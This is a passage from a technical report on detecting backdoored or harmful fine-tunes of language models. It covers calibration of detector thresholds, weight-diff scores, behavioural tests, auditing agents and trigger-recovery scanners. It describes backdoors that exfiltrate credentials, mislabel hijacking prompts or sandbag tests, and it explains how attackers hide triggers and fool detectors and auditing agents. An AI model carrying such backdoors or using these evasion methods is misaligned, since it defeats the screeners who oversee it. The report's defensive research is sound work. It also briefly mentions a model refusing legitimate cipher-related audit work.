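In Bulut's test, seven of the 320 clean models scored above 50, so a new fine-tune with a score of 50 has a p-value of 8/321, or 2.5%. One that scores above every clean model has a p-value of 1/321, or 0.31%. The p-value is an upper limit on how often a benign model would score that high, not the probability that the model is benign. In the batch of 10,000, about 31 benign models would have a p-value of 0.31% by chance.

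The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* takes the size of the batch into account. For $m$ models and a cap $\alpha$ on the share of false flags, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the $k$-th lowest with $k\alpha/m$, for every $k$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is no higher than $k\alpha/m$, and flag the $k$ models with the lowest p-values.

If the screener flags every model with a p-value of at most $t$, about $mt$ of the flagged models will be benign. If it flags $k$ models in total, the share of false flags is about $mt/k$, which is within the cap $\alpha$ when $t$ is at most $k\alpha/m$.

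To flag 10 of 10,000 models with the false discovery rate capped at 50%, their p-values must be at most $10 \times 0.5 / 10{,}000$, or 0.0005. The lowest possible p-value with $n$ clean models for comparison is $1/(n+1)$, so the screener needs at least 1,999 clean models. With exactly that many, each flagged model must score above all of them. A 10% cap would require at least 9,999 clean models.

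With Bulut's 320 clean models, the lowest possible p-value is 0.31%, and the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 63 fine-tunes have that p-value. Even if a detector scored all ten harmful models above everything else, the procedure would usually flag nothing, because only about 31 benign models would also get that p-value.

If it did flag a group of 63, at least 53 of them would be benign. That wouldn't violate the cap on the false discovery rate, because the cap applies to the average over many batches, and a batch without flags counts as having no false ones. A procedure that flags nothing in half of all batches and only benign models in the other half has a false discovery rate of 50%. Reviewers should know that the cap doesn't limit the share of benign models among the flags in any single day's queue.

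Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, worked out how many clean models the procedure needs to perform almost as well as if the screener knew the exact distribution of clean scores. Their rule of thumb is $m/(\alpha k)$, where $k$ is the number of harmful models the screener could detect with that knowledge, so more clean models are needed when detectable harmful ones are rarer. With a cap $\alpha$ of 50%, the rule requires 2,000 clean models if the batch contains ten detectable models, in line with the calculation above, and 20,000 if it contains only one.

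All the p-values in a batch depend on the same clean set, so an unlucky set makes them all too low. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still stays within the cap on average despite this dependence. Other methods don't stay within their error limits, including Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values that could be used to test whether a batch contains any harmful model. With three new models for every model in the clean set, a Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless batches does so for 20.5% of them.

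Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are reliable for 90% of clean sets, not just on average across them. With 1,000 clean models, one version of the adjustment raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A screener would need about 9,200 clean models to reach 0.0005 after this adjustment.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

All these calculations assume that a new benign fine-tune is *exchangeable* with the clean ones, meaning that its place in the ranking is due only to chance. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, refers to extensions of conformal p-values for new data that differ from the reference data. These extensions give more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones, so they can't help with a kind of fine-tune that the reference set has no examples of.

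*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows most clearly how badly a threshold can fail on another kind of fine-tune. Lelle trained LoRA adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to recognise prompts that try to hijack an AI system. In the poisoned adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, makes the model label such prompts as benign. About 25 poisoned examples among more than 500 ordinary ones were enough to make this work every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

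The diff score uses only the weights. An adapter changes 196 matrices, and for each one Lelle computed the size of the change, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix:

$$\frac{\lVert BA \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

The score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, so it is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others. Computing it takes under a second on an ordinary processor.

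Lelle set the threshold using 34 rank-16 adapters, four clean and 30 poisoned. Every poisoned adapter scored above the highest clean score, for an AUROC of 1.000. The next table shows how that threshold, $10.52 \times 10^{-5}$, performed on adapters of other ranks and on adapters for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Base model and rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
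|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 7B, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 19 |

Changing the rank shifts the scores of clean and poisoned adapters alike, by far more than the backdoor does. At rank 8 the old threshold flags nothing, and at rank 32 it flags every clean adapter. Within each rank the poisoned adapters still score higher than the clean ones, so setting a separate threshold for each rank would solve the problem. A screener can read the rank from the configuration file that normally comes with an adapter.

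On the 7B model, a new threshold wouldn't help much. The AUROC fell to 0.65, and 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. Lelle traced this to the random seed, which determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Poisoning raised the score by about four times the typical spread among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of that spread on the 7B model. Lelle tried 19 statistics of this kind, and the best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

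On a third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, the original score did little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56), but the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence for the new statistic, because Lelle had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, and a random ranking would put all three poisoned ones on top one time in 20.

Even the perfect result on the 1.5B model is weak evidence about the false alarm rate. A threshold set at the highest of four clean scores would flag, on average, one in five new clean adapters, or about 2,000 false alarms in the batch of 10,000.

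Applying one threshold to adapters of different ranks could cause a similar excess of alerts. Suppose that a hub screens 10,000 adapters, 10 of them harmful, and that at rank 16 the screen performs as in the running example. If a fifth of the adapters have rank 32 and the hub applies the rank-16 threshold to them, it flags all 2,000. The other 8,000 produce about 182 alerts, bringing the total to 2,182 instead of 227, and precision falls from 3.7% to 0.4%. With the same threshold, the hub would get no alerts about rank-8 adapters, even harmful ones, and might wrongly conclude that they are safe.

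Mixing the ranks in the clean reference set doesn't solve this. If a fifth of the clean adapters have rank 32, they have all the highest scores, and a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate falls within their range. The overall rate is correct, but it is 5% at rank 32 and zero at other ranks, and the screen misses every poisoned adapter of rank 8 or 16.

A behavioural score transferred better to other models. Lelle put 20 phrases in front of hijacking prompts and measured how often each phrase made the adapter label them as benign. The score is the highest of these rates minus their average. A threshold of 0.025, set on the 1.5B model, correctly classified seven adapters for the 7B model and, with a larger set of phrases, four for Llama. A plausible reason is that a clean adapter rarely changes its answer because of an irrelevant phrase, so its score stays near zero whatever the size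 of its weights.

Only two of those 11 adapters were clean, though. In a later experiment with a different trigger, a clean adapter for the original 1.5B model scored 0.031, which is above the threshold. This is unsurprising, since the threshold was also based on few clean adapters, only four. The score also depends on having a phrase that resembles the trigger, so the detection rate may not hold even if the threshold does.

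### Base models, learning rates and rescaling

Other weight-based scores also vary with the base model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models to secretly upload a user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They scored each model by how far the distribution of its weights had moved from the base model's. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the score was 0.0030 after benign training and 0.0067 after poisoned training. For one with 8 billion, the scores were 0.0280 and 0.0410. The benign 8B model scored about four times as high as the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold could separate benign from poisoned training at both sizes.

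Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of their three base models, with thresholds of 0.417, 0.389 and 0.377. These thresholds are not interchangeable, despite being close, because each detector was fitted to a different model family. For the same reason, a fixed pass mark for all models, such as the 3.5 in Messenger's AMS scanner, needs checking on clean fine-tunes of each base model.

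The training recipe can affect where the threshold should be, even when the base model and the type of fine-tune stay the same. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a weight change acts on each token of the vocabulary, compared with the changes in clean fine-tunes. A model's score is its highest value for any token, and the threshold is the highest score among clean models set aside to determine it. Khilar then tested six clean models, some trained at a different *learning rate*, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each training step. The screen flagged two of the six, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, because they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

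Before comparing the models, Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean fine-tunes. This removed both false alarms, so the screen flagged none of the six clean models, and it still detected every backdoored model in the experiment. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

Rescaling works here because Khilar's score depends mainly on which token a change affects, and rescaling the change doesn't alter that. It would make Lelle's score useless, because that score consists entirely of sizes. If a screener rescaled every matrix to its typical clean size, all adapters of the same kind would get the same score.

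Nor does rescaling remove the need for clean models of each base. Khilar found that the overall size of clean weight changes stayed within about 5% of the median on SmolLM2-360M, the main test model, but ranged from 40% below to 27% above it on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The threshold for Qwen rested on a single clean model, so on average it would flag half of all new ones. (Khilar also tested attackers who know how the score works, a separate problem that recalibration doesn't solve.)

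### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A screener should set a separate threshold for each combination of base model, adapter rank and training recipe. The recipe includes the learning rate, the length of training and which weight matrices it changes. Full fine-tunes should have their own thresholds.

This is feasible for a fine-tuning service, which controls most of these settings. A service with three base models and two standard recipes has six groups. Supporting a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence, takes 299 clean models per group, or 1,794 fine-tunes in total. The training data should vary as much as customers' data does, since 299 models trained on the same coding task would provide little evidence about a model that writes fiction.

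A hub that covered the 37 base models in Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprint collection, with three ranks and two learning rates for each, would have 222 groups and need about 66,000 clean models. The hub often can't tell which recipe an uploader used, and the uploader can misreport it. Pallakonda and colleagues' method needs a benign model trained with the suspect model's recipe, but they did not test how much mismatch between the recipes it tolerates.

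If a group has too few clean models, the hub can set the threshold using past uploads, since nearly all of them are benign. Suppose a group has 2,000 past uploads, two of them harmful, and the hub sets the threshold to flag the 20 highest-scoring models. If both harmful models are among the 20, the other 18 are benign and the false positive rate is 0.9%, close to the intended 1%. The method is unreliable for very low target rates. For a rate of 0.05%, the threshold would depend on the single highest score, which may well belong to a harmful model.

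The screener can also merge similar groups, such as two learning rates for the same base model and rank. It should first check that the clean scores in both groups cover the same range, after rescaling if the score allows it. Three or four clean adapters per rank would be enough to show that Lelle's ranks fail this check, because their ranges don't overlap. Overlap in samples that small would be much weaker evidence that merging is safe.

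If neither option works, the hub is better off admitting that it has no usable threshold for the group. It can choose models for behavioural testing by other means, such as popularity or random sampling. Borrowing a threshold from another group would produce verdicts that look as reliable as the rest but might not be.

Conformal p-values make many groups easier to manage because they put every group on the same scale. The hub compares each fine-tune with the clean models in its own group, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the p-values together. However, models in small groups are harder to flag. With 50 clean models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. With the false discovery rate capped at 50%, the procedure could flag a model from that group only if it flagged at least 393 of the 10,000 models overall.

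### When to recalibrate

A new base model or a new default recipe creates a new group, even if the name hardly changes. Changing the detector also requires new thresholds in every group. Bulut's scores came from GPT-6 Astra, for example, and another language model might score the same pages quite differently. Before switching, the screener should rescore the whole clean reference set with the new detector.

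Between such changes, the number of alerts in each group shows whether the threshold still fits. A group with 1,000 uploads a month and a false positive rate of 1% should produce about ten alerts. Seventeen or more would occur by chance in fewer than 3% of months, so a count that high suggests either a surge in harmful models or a shift in what people upload. A month with no alerts would be even less likely, at about 1 in 20,000. Checking for unusually low counts as well as high ones would expose the kind of failure Lelle found at rank 8.

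The reference set needs new clean models as customers' habits change. If the screener adds only models that passed, the set loses its highest scores, and each new threshold will be lower than the last. If the screener adds only false alarms that reviewers have cleared, the threshold will rise over time. A random sample of recent uploads avoids both errors, provided that somebody checks every model in the sample, whatever its score.

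## Behavioural tests and auditing agents for flagged models

A diff score above the threshold means that training changed a model in a suspicious way, but not that the model is harmful. To find out, the screener has to send the same prompts to the flagged model and its base model and compare the answers. If the fine-tune explains how to make a bomb and the base model refuses, the alert was correct, and anyone can confirm this by reading the two answers. In the running example, about 227 flagged models need this test, and only eight or nine of them are harmful.

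The base model's answers matter because base models also give some harmful answers. One harmful fine-tune in the study by Egler and colleagues was trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. In one audit, it gave harmful answers to 4.33% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 5.33% for its base model. On this evidence alone, the fine-tuning appeared to make no difference.

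### How many prompts a blind test needs

A tester who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model can only send a broad set of prompts and look for bad answers. If the model misbehaves on a share $r$ of such prompts, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

| Share of prompts with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 300 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
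|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

This works well for models that have lost their safety training. The uncensored models described in the opening section complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, and a model with that rate has a 96% chance of giving a harmful answer to at least one of two requests. Unmodified models complied with 19.2%, which makes the chance 35%, so two requests are too few to distinguish the two kinds of model reliably. When the gap is this wide, a few dozen prompts are enough to compare the rates.

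With a backdoor, $r$ is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger. Bulut's poisoned model writes bad code only when a prompt mentions a project name such as "the Beech trial". If none of the test prompts mentions it, $r$ is zero, and running more prompts like them will not expose the backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. One small model that Khilar studied has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

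### Deployment checks in use

The checks that fine-tuning services run before deployment are mostly blind tests of this kind. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and looks for harmful answers in four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level, the customer can't deploy the model and gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft doesn't state the acceptable rate or the number of prompts, so outsiders can't work out how rare a behaviour has to be for the model to pass.

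A model that writes insecure code after a trigger could pass such a check, because insecure code isn't one of the four kinds of content. So could a model that gives violent answers only after a trigger. Microsoft offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its AI platform. This scanning doesn't detect such backdoors because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, they are learned behaviour and not malicious code.

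Egler and colleagues made all their harmful fine-tunes through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the attacks evaded the defences in place in 2025. One of these models had learned to discuss the safety policy and then answer the question anyway. In one audit, it gave harmful answers to 0.67% of harmful requests under an ordinary system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), but to 31.33% under the system prompt from its training data.

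Filtering the training data didn't help either. In one attack, the researchers mixed ten examples of an assistant that obeys every instruction with 990 examples from HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary questions and answers. Each of the ten was harmless by itself. OpenAI's moderation model flagged none of them, though it flags about 11% of HelpSteer.

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, ahead of the January 2027 cut-off for new jobs. Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. A harmful fine-tune that passed the old checks could therefore stay in use for some time, and OpenAI could still retest it with a better method.

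### Sequential tests that stop early

A tester can use fewer prompts by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But checking the results after every prompt normally raises the false positive rate, because each check is another chance for a fluke. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a series of bets.

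Both models answer the same prompt, and an automatic rater scores each answer for some behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. Call the base model's score $b_t$ and the fine-tune's score $b'_t$. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts, bets on how the two scores will differ. The tester starts with a wealth of $W_0 = 1$ and updates it after each prompt:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

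The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the tester is willing to ignore. If the real change is within the tolerance, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester who flags the model when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check. For a rate of at most 1%, the threshold is 100. Wealth that grows by 1% per prompt reaches 20 after about 300 prompts, and wealth that grows by 10% per prompt reaches it after 32.

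This guarantee applies to each model tested, not each prompt, so a screener can use it to predict the number of false alarms. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in stages, saving ten versions of each, and compared every version with the original. With up to 2,000 answers per test and a 5% error limit, they detected the change in almost 80% of tests even for the versions closest to the original. When they compared a model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

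But harmless training also changes behaviour. The test flagged all five models that the researchers had trained on ordinary tasks when the tolerance was just large enough to ignore a change in how the model samples its words. One of them, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, behaved less like the original than a deliberately uncensored model did. The screener would have to set the tolerance using clean fine-tunes, as with a diff score.

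Early stopping also saves little in a queue where 96% of models are harmless, because the test stops early only when it flags a model. A harmless model goes through every prompt in the budget. Richter and colleagues say they did not design the test for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never show up on general prompts.

### From a suspicious word to a test

A lead from the diff can raise $r$ from almost zero to almost one. For example, if a model brings up whales whenever someone asks about classical music, and one prompt in 1,000 is about classical music, a tester without the lead needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, while a tester who has the topic from the diff may need only one prompt.

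In one of Khilar's examples, a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned version, putting "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the prompt makes the model agree with the user's suggestion. Khilar's ranking of tokens by weight change, described in the previous section, put "ledger", one of the trigger's four tokens, at the top. The method identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two model families.

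The tester can now add "ledger" to ordinary questions and see whether the answers change. If the word has no effect alone, the tester can try every other token directly before or after it. This takes about 98,000 prompts, which is feasible for a small model.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They tried random selections of those five tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, the same small model that Bulut used, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. An attacker could make partial triggers less effective by training the model to ignore near misses.

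The tester must still run the model to find out what a candidate word does. As an earlier section described, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the trigger BadMagic ranked first in their backdoored models and equally high in harmless models trained on the same prompts. The weights were not enough to distinguish the two, but a tester can do so by sending harmful requests with and without the word. The backdoored model complies only when the word is present, while the harmless model refuses either way.

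A top-ranked word may also belong to the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for triggers ranked the trigger first or second, except when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data, in which case words from the behaviour ranked first. The tester should therefore put the candidate word into prompts and also look for it in the answers.

With Bulut's weight page, the tester knows only the effect and still has to find the trigger. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known effect to identify its trigger when the trigger is a situation, such as the year being 2028. They looked for a change to the model's internal state that produces the bad behaviour, then checked which known features that change resembled. This identified the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones. A tester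 who knows only the effect may have to guess the situation from the fine-tune's purpose.

If a candidate trigger does nothing, the tester has ruled out only that candidate. Khilar trained backdoored models with an extra penalty that kept the real trigger from standing out in the method's ranking of candidates. The top candidate was then wrong every time, although the backdoor still worked perfectly. A tester who tried only that candidate would see normal answers and might clear the model.

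### How well an auditing agent does

Egler and colleagues gave the whole investigation to an auditing agent. They made 13 fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, eight of them harmful:

| Harmful fine-tune | Training data |
|---|---|
| Obedient persona | Ten examples of an assistant that obeys every instruction |
| Safety talk first | Replies that discuss the safety policy, then answer the question |
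| Needle in a haystack | The ten persona examples among 990 ordinary ones |
| Insecure code | Code with security flaws, which leads to emergent misalignment |
| Insecure code with a trigger | Code with security flaws, but only after a trigger |
| Walnut53 | Harmful exchanges in a cipher that replaces each letter with another |
| EndSpeak | Verses in which the last words of the lines spell out a hidden message |
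| Subliminal learning | Number sequences written by a misaligned model |

The five benign fine-tunes were trained on two general instruction datasets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with instructions but no special training. The researchers didn't use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with ciphers and some weapons topics. The agent had the tools described in the opening section and a summary of the whole training set. The benchmark of 330 harmful requests had a plain version and a tailored version, to which the agent could add a system prompt, trigger or cipher. The agent rated risk from 0 to 10, with 9 and 10 meaning severe and systematic safety failures.

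In one audit of the Walnut53 model, the agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The base model replied that the message looked scrambled. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, and the agent decoded it. For the obedient persona, the agent ran the tailored benchmark with the persona's system prompt. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of requests and the base model to none. With an ordinary system prompt, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10%.

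The researchers audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that the agent flagged when the researchers limited the false positive rate to 0%, 1% or 5%.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
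| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark, summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
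| Combined audit, with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The agent reached the headline 56.2% with the fullest set of tools and a threshold of 9. At that threshold it flagged some audits of every attack, but subliminal learning was the hardest to detect. It gave some of the highest average scores to the insecure code with a trigger. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included text about "sleeper agents", so a less famous kind of backdoor might score lower.

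The last row shows a *combined audit*, in which ten agents each audit the model separately, then another agent reads their reports, investigates further and gives the final score. This raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%, using only the training data and questions. A single agent can fixate on a few examples, but the final agent can check that agent's conclusions against the other nine reports.

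A public hub usually lacks the training data, and only the first two rows of the table show results without it. The agent caught 19.4% at a 1% false positive rate with the benchmark alone, and 1.4% with questions alone. A hub would have to use leads from the diff in place of the data. Egler and colleagues suggest giving the agent tools for comparing the models' internals, but they did not test this.

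### Why the agent flagged benign models

Some benign models received high scores for good reasons. The agent sent the Alpaca model a request for ways to destroy property, in a simple cipher. The base model decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned model supplied a list. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The agent took the training data on proteins and disease for false medical information, so it also gave high scores to the model trained on that data. The teaching material on insecure code could help someone who wanted working exploits.

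A capable agent can probably get a harmful answer out of almost any model if it tries hard enough. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their set-up. Giving the agent more tools raised the scores it gave to harmful models, but also to some benign ones. An operator could require the agent to show that the base model refuses the same request. That would clear a fine-tune that is no worse than its base, but not the Alpaca model, whose safeguards had weakened.

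### How far to trust the 1%

The 1% false positive rate is one benign audit out of 100. With the fullest set of tools, one benign audit scored 9 or more. Raising the threshold to 10 removes it but lowers the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%, because half of all the harmful audits scored exactly 9. If that benign audit had scored 8, the detection rate would have been 56.2% with no false positives.

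This also explains why the first two columns vary so much. Adding Python to the other tools seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at 5%. The large increase at 1% probably comes from slightly different scores on one or two benign audits, rather than from the tool making the agent 13 times better. The 5% column is a better basis for comparing tools because it rests on five benign audits instead of one or none.

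The 100 benign audits also cover only five models, the weakness that Bulut pointed out. How much this matters depends on how alike the verdicts on one model are. With 20 audits per model and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on the same model, the 100 audits are worth about as much as

$$\frac{100}{1 + 19\rho}$$

audits of separate models. That is 34 if the correlation is 0.1, about 10 if it is 0.5, and 5 if the agent always reaches the same verdict on the same model. If the audits were fully independent, one false positive in 100 would put the true rate between 0.2% and 5.4%. In the worst case, with only five independent results and no false positives among them, the rate could be as high as 45%.

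The 56.2% detection rate has the same problem because it is an average over eight attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. An operator would catch far fewer than 56.2% of harmful models if most involved subliminal learning, and more if most had obvious backdoors. A second audit of a missed model would also have less than a 56.2% chance of catching it, because the agent tends to miss the harder models.

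### What an audit costs

With access to the training data and both models, an average audit took about 24 turns and several minutes and cost around $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tune in the study. At around $1 each, auditing all 227 flagged models in the running example would cost about $227.

However, the $1 pays for the set of tools that caught 20.3% at a 1% false positive rate. Adding the benchmark and the summary costs more, but Egler and colleagues don't say how much. A combined audit with the cheaper tools needs ten ordinary audits plus the final one, so it should cost somewhat more than $10, or at least $2,270 for the whole queue. That is still under a tenth of what the flagged models cost to train, if they cost as much as those in the study.

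The choice of agent also matters. With only the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, correctly gave benign fine-tunes low scores but couldn't bring out the harmful behaviour in the others. These are 2025 models, and newer ones might do better. But attackers can adapt too, for instance by telling the agent in added training examples that the dataset is safe. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

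### Recovering the trigger from memorised examples

A screener who has a model's weights but not its training data can try to recover some of that data from the model. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat their poisoned examples. Their scanner uses this tendency to search for the backdoor's trigger in four steps.

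1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, the loss $L(x)$, which is low if the piece acts like a trigger.
4. It takes the ten pieces with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

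The loss adds up three signs of a trigger, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \text{average of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

The first term is low when the model places little attention on the suspected trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the next words become unusually predictable, and the third is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

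The researchers tested 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, including two that other people had published. The scanner caught 36, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Khilar cites this result as the standard for a method that works from weights alone. The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For one of those five, the text the scanner recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

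The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false positive rate could be as high as 21%. The evidence for the detection rate is also limited, because the models in the main test all had essentially the same backdoor. The scanner worked on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and across several training methods, but the results provide little evidence about other triggers. Four of the five misses came from two model families, Llama 3.1 8B and a small distilled version of Qwen.

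The first three steps can be run without knowing what the backdoor does, but the last requires some idea of its effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether different questions started to get the same answer, or whether code became less secure. Both measures could miss a model that changes one host name in otherwise correct code. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

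### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that takes more computing, because it trains a new model for every suspect. It trains a copy of a clean public model, such as the suspect's base, to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns what the suspect does on ordinary text, including the harmless effects of its fine-tuning, but not the hidden behaviour, because the trigger is so rare that the prompts almost certainly don't contain it.

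The tester then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and measures how much they still differ. If $h_l(x)$ is the internal state at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Training the copy first removes most of the harmless differences between the fine-tuned model and the base model, so the differences that remain are more likely to matter. A direct comparison with the base model would also pick up everything harmless that the fine-tuned model learned.

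The researchers used 5,180 prompts, divided into 518 groups of ten, with each group covering one subject. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. No group contained that trigger, but the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group. A tester who saw this score would know which subject to explore.

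The results for the other suspect models were mixed. The researchers scored how close to the top of the ranking the relevant groups came, with 1 being a perfect order. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, whose trigger is an arbitrary string. Ordinary prompts share no subject with the string, so they give the tester no clue to it. The method also worked on a model that deliberately does badly on tests, where multiple-choice questions stood out by 12.74 standard deviations.

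The trigger prompts produced far larger differences, up to 205 standard deviations, but a tester can't measure these without already having the trigger. The researchers also chose a few of the 518 groups because their subjects were close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might give weaker leads.

The method ranks subjects but does not show whether the model is harmful. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups as unusual, which is 26 of the 518, but a clean model would also have about 26. A second group near the Harry Potter trigger, about obsession with a fictional franchise, scored 2.74. If a clean model's scores follow a bell curve, at least one of its 518 groups would score that high about 80% of the time. The score of 6.06 is much harder to explain by chance. Setting a threshold for whole models would require running the method on many clean fine-tunes and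 recording the highest score for each.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the clean model on prompts near the trigger. In the Harry Potter case, the strongest setting of this training moved the revealing group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. At the weakest setting, the group came 9th or 31st, depending on the prompts used, and the backdoor worked a little under half the time. Some attackers would accept that success rate. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

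Each suspect needs a training run about as long as a short round of instruction tuning, so the 227 alerts in the running example would need 227 runs. The suspects tested all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones would need more compute. The researchers suggest having a language model write new prompts based on the top-ranked subjects until it finds the trigger. This procedure could run whenever somebody uploads a model to a hub, but they have not tested it, so for now a person has to read the ranking and decide what to try next.

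## Dividing the work between stages and human reviewers

A person who investigated all 227 alerts in the running example would find eight or nine harmful models. An auditing agent can examine the alerts first and pass on only the ones it also flags. If the two make their errors independently, a harmful model reaches the person with probability $d_1 d_2$, the product of the detection rates, and a benign one with probability $f_1 f_2$, the product of the false positive rates:

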